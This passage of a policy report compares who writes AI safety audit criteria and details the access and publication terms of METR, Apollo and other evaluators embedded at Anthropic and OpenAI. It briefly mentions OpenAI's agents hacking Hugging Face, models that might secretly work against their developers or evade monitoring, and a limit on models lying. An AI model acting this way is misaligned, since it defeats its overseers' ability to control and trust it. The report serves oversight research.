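| A model reaches the level below, and staff use it widely | OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment | OpenAI applies "appropriate safety mitigations" |
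| Internal use | The framework covers agents that substantially extend the frontier, even if only staff use them | The framework covers internal use "in some cases" |
| OpenAI changes the text | OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year | OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |

The legal document is stricter about announcing changes, but it has no equivalent of the promise to halt development. It also omits the clause at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. If a similar dispute arose now, critics would find it harder to argue that OpenAI had broken the framework it uses to comply with California law.

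The threat of a fine gives companies an understandable reason to keep detailed promises out of a legal document. Anthropic could be fined for a lapse like its three-day testing delay if the deadline were in its legal framework, while a company that had never set a deadline would not face that risk. Mowshowitz sees the same problem in OpenAI's case, where the law would penalize the company for making good commitments and honestly admitting it had not met them.

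A single document would also have constrained Anthropic less than Gallagher's account suggests. Johnston himself told Nolan that the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it "as needed", as long as the company does not violate the plan or lie about it. Anthropic could therefore have put its pledge in the legal document and still removed it in February. But until then, the risk of a fine for breaking the pledge would have made it more credible.

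The two sides agree about what Anthropic published, so no test log or set of minutes could resolve this complaint. The company could at least help readers by marking each promise in its voluntary policy as legally binding or not. Lawmakers should decide whether it is free to make that choice.

### Four kinds of failure

The four disputes have different causes. They look alike in news reports because in each one a critic accuses a company of not following its framework and the company disagrees.

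| Company | Main failure | What the two sides disagreed about | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unclear wording | Whether the safeguards were required without long-range autonomy | A published interpretation before staff used the model, and a robust test of autonomy |
| Google | Missing evidence | Which model was running, and whether the old tests covered it | Release logs and dated test results |
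| xAI | Unclear scope | Whether a limit on lying applied to a coding model | A statement of which models the limit covered |
| Anthropic | Choice of document | Whether detailed promises belong in the framework that the law enforces | A decision by lawmakers, because the facts are not in dispute |

The categories overlap. OpenAI's case also involves missing evidence, since a good test of autonomy would have mattered on either reading of the clause. Google's case also involves vague wording, since its trigger contains the word "material". For each case, the table gives the problem a reviewer would have to solve first, because solving the others would achieve little until then. For example, even with a perfect autonomy test, a reviewer would not have known whether OpenAI's framework made autonomy a condition.

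Advocates of specific commitments could fairly claim that better drafting would have prevented the OpenAI and xAI disputes. But the xAI case also shows that a commitment can name a test, set an exact limit and state a clear consequence, yet still fail to say which models it covers. Drafters tend to concentrate on the numerical limit, but they also need to say whether the commitment applies to specialist models, updates, models that only staff use, and new modes of an existing model. Three of these four disputes arose over such cases.

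Google's case is the best argument for independent review. Outsiders had to use a benchmark score and the date of the next release to guess which model was running, while Google staff could have looked it up. A reviewer could have kept the details confidential and reported only whether Google had tested the model it released.

A company that saw only the press coverage of these disputes might conclude that it is safer to publish less. Critics could accuse OpenAI because it published a long system card admitting that its monitoring was inadequate and its autonomy tests were weak. They could accuse xAI because its MASK score was public. Google had published less about its update, so the case against it is weaker.

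No regulator appears to have published a finding on any of the four disputes by December 2026. After the GPT-5.3-Codex release, OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with California's law. The state Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating, which leaves open whether OpenAI complied. xAI released its coding model before the law took effect, and the complaint against Anthropic does not allege a violation.

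In the three disputes about compliance, the company interpreted its own promise when it had a product to release. It would help if someone else had to approve the interpretation beforehand. Tax authorities in many countries similarly give businesses advance rulings on how a rule applies to a planned transaction. An AI company could ask an outside reviewer for a written ruling whenever staff think a clause does not apply to a new model, and publish the ruling with the system card. The reviewer might still interpret the clause generously, but the company would have to raise any ambiguity in its wording before the day of the release.

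## Who should write the criteria that auditors apply

An outside reviewer who gives a company a written ruling on an unclear clause is also writing part of the standard. So is an auditor who has to decide what "thorough" testing means because nobody else has. It would be better to settle such questions before the audit begins. The company itself, an industry group, an independent standards body or a government could do this, and all four kinds of organization have already produced something that an auditor of AI companies could use.

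### The company: California's SB 53

California makes safety frameworks compulsory but lets companies write them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework, comply with it, and describe in it how the company approaches ten topics:

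1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
3. applying safeguards when a model reaches them
4. reviewing the safeguards before release or extensive internal use
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
8. responding to serious incidents
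9. governing all of this internally
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models

The law lists the topics a company must cover but leaves almost all of the answers to the company. A company could cover the fifth topic by writing that it uses outside assessors when it thinks they would help, and an auditor would probably have to accept that as a description of its approach. The first topic could bring in an external standard, but only if the company chooses to adopt one. The Legislature wrote in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was needed because developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough. The law made reporting mandatory but standardized only the list of topics.

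A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. It may weaken the framework if it gives a reason. Staff could be working under the weaker version for a month before the public sees it.

When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the company was honest about what it removed.

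Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and much less for the largest. The law does not require an audit.

The law also has two bans on misleading statements, one covering false claims about complying with the framework and the other covering false claims about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The second ban is not limited to any particular document, so a company that falsely claimed to have kept a promise in its voluntary policy might break the law even if it had left that promise out of its legal framework. Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company in a dispute like OpenAI's over GPT-5.3-Codex would argue that its reading of the clause was reasonable.

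An auditor working from SB 53 could check that the framework exists, that it covers the ten topics, and that the company gave reasons for each change. Beyond that, the auditor could check the company only against what it chose to promise.

### An industry group: the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, it carries no legal weight, although Trump called it "morally binding". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of checks:

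- The company runs "robust internal controls" that monitor its models in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

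The company designs the controls, so it also decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully report that a weak filter was operating as intended. Under the current Accord, auditors therefore review each company's compliance with criteria that the company wrote itself.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which could produce shared criteria. On 3 December, their representatives met members of the administration's AI task force, and the White House announced some dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

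On that timetable, the companies hire their auditors at least a month before the minimum standards are due. Under ISAE 3000, accountants are supposed to confirm that suitable criteria exist before accepting an engagement. The word "internal" also leaves it unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own.

The dates are easy to check, since anyone with access to the contract can tell whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December. What the auditor must then do is much harder to determine. The National Law Review points out that the Accord doesn't specify the auditor's qualifications, what counts as independence, how to test, what to report or whether to publish anything. The Accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious problem.

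Companies have some advantages in writing the criteria, since they know the technology best and can change a standard without waiting for a legislature. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes this flexibility and prefers letting companies choose their auditors to having the government license them. But it also asks who will decide whether controls are "robust", and notes that smaller companies have no say in rules that may later govern them. A new developer that never signed on would not be bound by the standard.

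Competitors also have a reason to agree on terms that the least careful company among them can already meet, since that company can refuse anything stricter. Competition law may limit what they can discuss. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that joint standard-setting may raise antitrust concerns and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement about how to record a test should be easier to defend under competition law than one about when to release a model.

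### Whether the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

The Accord has no penalties, but the Cato Institute thinks publishing the commitments could let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, punish companies that break them. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim would probably mislead customers acting reasonably and would matter to their decisions.

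Privacy policies are the closest precedent. The FTC has long treated a company that breaks its published privacy policy as having deceived its customers, even if no law dictated what the policy had to say. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about how private their information was, and accepted an FTC order about its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order. The penalty came only after Facebook broke the order because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind.

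The argument is strongest when an AI company makes a specific claim. If a company told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would have a straightforward case. It would struggle to disprove a claim that the controls were "robust", because reasonable people could disagree about what the word means. A company that makes a promise in good faith and then fails to keep it has not necessarily deceived anyone.

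The FTC's chairman also helps lead the task force that deals with the signatories, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). He may learn of a broken promise sooner than another regulator would, but he might also be reluctant to announce that an agreement his own task force oversees has failed. The Cato Institute worries instead that officials could punish companies selectively and with little justification, because nobody has defined the government's powers under the Accord.

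### Risk management standards from ISO

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards that national bodies agree on by consensus, so AI companies can influence them but do not control them. ISO 31000 is its general guide to managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts that guide to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares these and some related standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of its co-authors work for standards organizations, so they may be inclined to see value in standards.

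An auditor could take several questions from the ISO standards and put them to an AI company. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organization should consider how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences when it decides how much risk is acceptable. Most AI frameworks set thresholds by capability instead, and rarely explain how a capability corresponds to a level of risk. If a company has a "High" level for biology and another for hacking, readers cannot tell whether the two are equally dangerous. An auditor could ask for the document that connects each level to a likelihood and a severity, and report if there isn't one.

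The standards also separate the managers accountable for risk from the people who oversee them, and require enough staff and money for the work. Ziosi and colleagues found that most frameworks are unclear about resources or do not address them.

Under ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, a manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could affect the danger. In the dispute over Google's Deep Think, a similar rule would have required Google to record why its tests of Gemini 3 Pro still covered the update.

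In other ways, the standards fit frontier AI badly. An ISO risk assessment normally starts from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic moved its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. The companies have also developed practices that the general standards lack, including quick tests that trigger deeper ones, evaluations that give a model the tools a real user might add, and reporting channels for serious incidents. Ziosi and colleagues note that outside testing rarely features in the standards, though several AI frameworks at least mention it.

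ISO 31000 gives guidance rather than requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it. It also lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed every step in the right order, even if the company had chosen at the start to accept a reckless level of risk.

### How accountants separated the work

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which companies fund but do not run, writes American accounting rules. In 1973 it replaced a committee of the accountants' professional institute, whose part-time members critics thought were too close to their clients. The board's members work full time and must cut their ties with former employers. The SEC has the legal power to set accounting rules for listed companies, but it generally recognizes the board's. Since 2002, the board's funding has come mainly from a compulsory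 fee on listed companies, so a company that dislikes a rule cannot withdraw its money.

In financial reporting, one board writes the criteria, the company prepares its accounts, an outside auditor checks them, and a different board inspects the auditor. If AI safety reporting worked the same way, a company could not pass by promising little, and an auditor would not have to decide what "sufficient" means for each client. Results would also be roughly comparable across companies.

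But formal independence did not protect the accounting board from political pressure. In 1993 it proposed that companies count the stock options they gave staff as an expense, which would have lowered their reported profits. Technology companies lobbied hard against the plan, the Senate voted 88 to 9 to condemn it, and the board settled for requiring companies to disclose the cost in a note. It made the expense compulsory only in 2004, after the Enron scandal. A board for AI would deal with some of the world's richest companies and would probably face similar campaigns.

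An AI standards board would also have a harder subject than accounting. Accountants disagree about how to value an option, but they have market prices and centuries of bookkeeping, while the board would have no agreed way to measure how much a model helps someone build a weapon. It could start with records of who tested what and when, which need no new science. It would also need some way to make companies use its rules, as the SEC makes listed companies follow accounting standards. A law like SB 53 could do this by requiring developers to follow a recognized standard, instead of only describing how they approach standards.

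### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that several private regulators compete to write the rules. Governments would decide what outcomes they want and license the regulators to achieve them. AI companies, including Anthropic, would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Each regulator would choose its own methods, and the government would check that it met the required outcomes and could revoke its licence if it did not. Regulators that found cheaper or better methods would win clients, so the rules could improve faster than they probably would under a single agency.

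The plan depends on the government being able to tell which regulators do a good job. That is possible for harms like car crashes, which happen often enough to count, but AI catastrophes would be far rarer. Suppose the target is a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year. Companies under a good regulator meet it and have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe. Companies under a lax regulator run twice the risk and still have about an 82% chance. After a decade, the government would probably have no evidence to distinguish the two regulators, while clients would have had good reason to move to the lax one if it charged less or required less of them.

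The government would therefore have to judge regulators on something more frequent, such as how often their clients' safeguards fail a surprise test. Somebody would have to write criteria for that test, so there would still be the question of who should write them, which the market was meant to settle.

California's SB 813 started as a version of this idea. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and the companies that make them. Certification would have given companies some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage, and therefore a reason to seek it voluntarily. But an organization that earns money by granting certifications that carry legal protection has a strong incentive to be lenient. Much would have depended on how closely the state examined each organization's standards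 before designating it.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

The 2025 version of a related bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits. It would also have given the public a way to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Crowell & Moring reported in October 2026 that new California laws create a validation process for AI auditors.

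Audit firms have been asking for stricter audit requirements. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that under the Accord two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, defined criteria, independent checks on audit quality and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that an audit firm is competent and impartial. Her examples of conflicts include a firm reviewing controls it helped to design.

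Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so the rules she proposes would help her firm against competitors without accreditation. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, openly makes the commercial argument that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from those who undercut them. Both firms may still be right, because a company that can hire whichever auditor charges least and asks the fewest questions will get a report that means very little.

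But accreditation mostly determines who may audit. A well-qualified auditor who checks a company against a vague framework will still reach a vague conclusion. Accreditation designed around accounting and security firms could also exclude organizations such as METR, which know frontier models well but may lack the formal credentials. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals automatically qualify to assess every part of an AI system. This suggests accrediting teams for particular tasks instead of one kind of firm for everything.

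Some criteria also come from businesses with a commercial interest in them. Desai praises a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, the underwriting company that helps fund AVERI. It combines a standard examination of a company's security controls, known as SOC 2, with AIUC's own certification for AI agents, and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests suit a fast-changing product much better than a five-year review. But AIUC would earn more if more companies sought its certificate, so it is worth checking who else had a say in the criteria.

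### Government: the EU Code and Illinois

The European Union has the most detailed official criteria. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives them one way to show that they do. Independent experts drafted the Code in a process organized by the European Commission, and companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on the drafts. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply either way. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

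The Code's safety and security chapter requires a company's framework to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the company's model has not yet reached. The framework must also explain how the company will decide whether the risk at each tier is acceptable. SB 53 requires a company only to describe its approach to thresholds. An auditor using the Code could find that a threshold did not comply because it could not be measured.

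The company must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model when it puts the model on the market, or shortly after in some cases. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The STREAM reporting standard rewards a similar disclosure. The company must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see for themselves what the model did.

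Under the Code, a company must have qualified independent evaluators test its model unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one the company has already assessed, or unless the company searched early enough and could not find anyone suitable. A public call open for 20 working days is one example of such a search. An auditor could check when the search began and who applied. The exception for similar models gives the company more discretion, because the company makes the first judgement about whether a model is "similarly safe".

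Most of this detail goes to the AI Office. Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public therefore depends on officials to read the full reports carefully and act on them.

By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. Crowell & Moring, describing the recent wave of state laws, mention safety audits only in Illinois. Requiring audits may give auditors the access they need, but someone must still supply detailed criteria. If auditors in Illinois mainly check whether companies follow their own frameworks, they will be able to catch broken promises that California might miss, but they will be no better able to address weak promises.

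Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex disputes both support the point about records.

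Governments are the only authors on this list that can make everyone comply, including companies that would never sign an accord, but their criteria are the slowest to correct. The National Law Review suggests that a legal requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than one that specifies how to build a model. Ball's worry that officials would make safety practices worse is a much stronger objection to a compulsory biology test than to a duty to keep dated records.

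### The same omission under different criteria

A company might release its most capable model yet without outside testing. Whether an auditor could call this a breach depends almost entirely on who wrote the criteria.

| Criteria | What an auditor could conclude |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | It is a breach only if the company's own framework promised outside tests |
| White House Accord | It is probably not a breach, because the external auditor checks the company's controls and nothing clearly requires outside tests of each model |
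| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | It is not a breach of a requirement, because both give guidance, though the auditor could criticize the lack of outside expertise |
| EU Code of Practice | It is a breach unless one of the two exceptions applies |

The EU's criterion sets a default, and the company must justify any departure from it. This gives the clearest answer while leaving room for cases in which an outside test is unnecessary or impossible.

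### A fixed core, with "comply or explain" for the rest

British company law has used a similar method, known as "comply or explain", for decades. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, a listed company must either follow each provision, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, or explain publicly why it has not. AI companies could use this method for practices that depend on unsettled science, alongside a short set of criteria that allow no exceptions.

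Kaplow's cost argument suggests what to put in the core. Rules are worth writing for questions that come up repeatedly, and every release raises the same questions about which model staff tested, when they tested it and who approved it. A workable core might have five criteria:

- Each commitment states which models it covers, including updates and models that only staff use.
- Before each release, the company records the exact version it tested, the tests, their dates and results, and who approved the release.
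- If staff decide that a commitment does not apply to a model, they write down the reason before acting on that decision, and the company publishes it with the system card.
- The company publishes every change to its framework before the change takes effect, with a marked-up comparison and a reason.
- An independent auditor with access to these records checks them every year and publishes the scope and conclusion of the audit.

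None of these requires anyone to measure the probability of a catastrophe, and a company could meet them for many generations of models without changing its methods. They would also cost a small developer much less than a laboratory study.

The second part would include practices such as stating a risk tolerance, commissioning outside tests of every major model and promising to halt development. A useful explanation for departing from one of them would name the practice, describe what the company did instead and give a date for reconsidering. A company might write, "We did not commission outside biology tests because this model scored lower than our last one on all three of our own tests. We will commission them for our next major model, or by 1 June, whichever comes first." An auditor could check the scores and the date, but not whether the decision was wise.

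SOC 2 examinations already divide the work in a similar way. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, each company designs its own controls to meet them, and the auditor tests those controls. Many software companies buy these examinations because their customers ask for them.

The four disputes described earlier are a reasonable test of the design. xAI would have had to state whether its limit on lying covered coding models. Google would have had a record of which version was running as Deep Think and which version staff had tested. Before its staff used GPT-5.3-Codex widely, OpenAI would have had to write down why it thought the misalignment safeguards did not apply. Critics might still have rejected that reasoning, but they would have seen it sooner. The design would have made little difference to Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, because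 Anthropic explained that decision at length, although explaining a decision well does not make it safe.

Explanations can also become a formality. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 large non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. It found that compliance with the British code rose over time, but companies that departed from it often gave standard explanations. An AI company could likewise write "we considered outside testing disproportionate" in every system card. The core could limit this by making each explanation expire after a year and requiring the auditor to list any that the company had merely repeated.

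British shareholders who dislike a company's explanation can vote against its directors, but most people at risk from an AI system have no such power over its developer. Large customers and insurers could apply some pressure by refusing to deal with companies that give poor explanations, and California's ban on misleading statements could deter companies from giving false ones. Neither would do much about an explanation that is accurate and alarming, so the hardest question is which practices should eventually move into the core, where companies would no longer have the option of explaining why they don't follow them.

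Companies should not decide alone when a practice moves into the core, since they would be deciding when to give up their own exemptions. An independent board like those that set accounting standards, with government recognition and compulsory funding, would be a better choice. For example, it could move a practice into the core once most leading companies had followed it for two years, because by then the others could hardly claim that it was impossible.

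Creating such a board would take time, but the companies that signed the White House Accord could adopt the five core criteria before it exists. They must write minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and including the criteria in those standards would give their new auditors something definite to check.

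## What outside evaluators may see and publish

Auditors need to see the records to make use of good criteria, and they must be free to publish for the public to learn what they find. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring in embedded evaluators with nearly the same access as their own staff. By mid-November, both had agreed on terms with outside organizations.

### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

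METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. It once described its work with AI companies as informal pilots and argued in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that evaluators needed formal arrangements and commitments on access. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by its models, METR (2025) used non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

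In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them (METR, 2026). The review gave readers an outside opinion on the redacted passages, which they could not see themselves.

METR's next review, in May, covered one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, the one on models that automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, with an appendix on how they differed. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's evidence included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR did not assess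 whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, so readers had less help judging the omissions than in March.

These reviews let METR compare Anthropic's argument with some of the evidence behind it. They were less suited to finding evidence that Anthropic overlooked or didn't offer, because METR worked mostly from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. They also covered the Risk Reports in pieces. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews of two sections of the August report, published on 20 October and 5 November. Even if METR agreed with both sections, readers would still have to decide whether the whole report supports Anthropic's case that the benefits of its models justify the risks.

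### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

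Reuters describes three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

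METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Anthropic gives six METR staff hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. It also encourages employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, although *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic may share some details of architecture after internal approval. These exclusions are understandable, but each could hide something relevant to safety. Customer data shows how people misuse a model. Some records of a serious incident may be privileged because lawyers often help to handle it. A model's architecture can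 affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can then describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR cannot publish the redacted information even if it disagrees with the redaction, but it could complain publicly if Anthropic removed something merely because it was embarrassing.

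SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has much weaker rights. As a first-tier evaluator, it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. If the new review never appears, outsiders won't know whether SecureBio found a serious problem or just didn't finish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

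### Bargaining over publication

Anthropic's terms for METR followed difficult negotiations. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had written in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One of the two people said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

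The companies were worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but was not seeking to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

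The worry about leaks has some basis. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as allowing researchers to read transcripts only from models they are authorized to access. According to Boero, METR's embedded team at Anthropic is also separated from its METR colleagues. This separation should reduce the risk of leaks, but it also makes it harder for METR to notice when two companies have the same problem.

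In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. The terms Anthropic announced the next day come close to METR's proposal on redactions.

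### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had tried a much more restrictive arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

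On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quote the company's descriptions of their work:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.
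- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards), and OpenAI intends to have it assess the monitoring system again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

OpenAI wrote that assessors would get access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include unfinished versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

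Apollo has agreed to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are more specific than most commitments in the published safety frameworks. For example, one attempt during internal use would disprove the third claim. But as OpenAI describes the work, none of the four organizations will check whether the company followed its Preparedness Framework. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, Apollo might help establish what the model could do, but it would have no mandate to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

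Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may well be useful, but findings meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers give the public little assurance.

Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may withhold information that is technically infeasible to provide, poses a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. It has agreed not to withhold or remove anything just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

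A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if it can confirm the claim independently, for example from system logs, or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

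The rule protects OpenAI from careless or mistaken remarks. It is much less reasonable for problems that leave no other evidence, such as informal pressure on a team, because Apollo could report them only if OpenAI confirmed them. OpenAI may also have legal reasons to refuse to confirm a problem. ITPro reports that California had sued the company that week over dozens of incidents involving its models, and a formal statement to Apollo could become evidence in court. A refusal would therefore not necessarily mean that the engineer was right.

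### Whether OpenAI met Altman's pledge

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics think the November agreements provide much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She adds that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

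Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. If anyone else contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

OpenAI responds that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects these relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House Accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge.

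The critics are right about the pledge, at least so far. Unlike an ordinary employee, Apollo's team cannot message a colleague without asking permission. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still provide the access Altman promised.

"Employee-like" is also a vague standard, because a lawyer and a researcher at the same company can open very different files. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessment teams is easier to check, because an auditor could list the systems those teams can use and see which ones METR can also use.

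### The dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which examined the incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

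Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. All three worried that their dismissal would frighten their former colleagues. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, they urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

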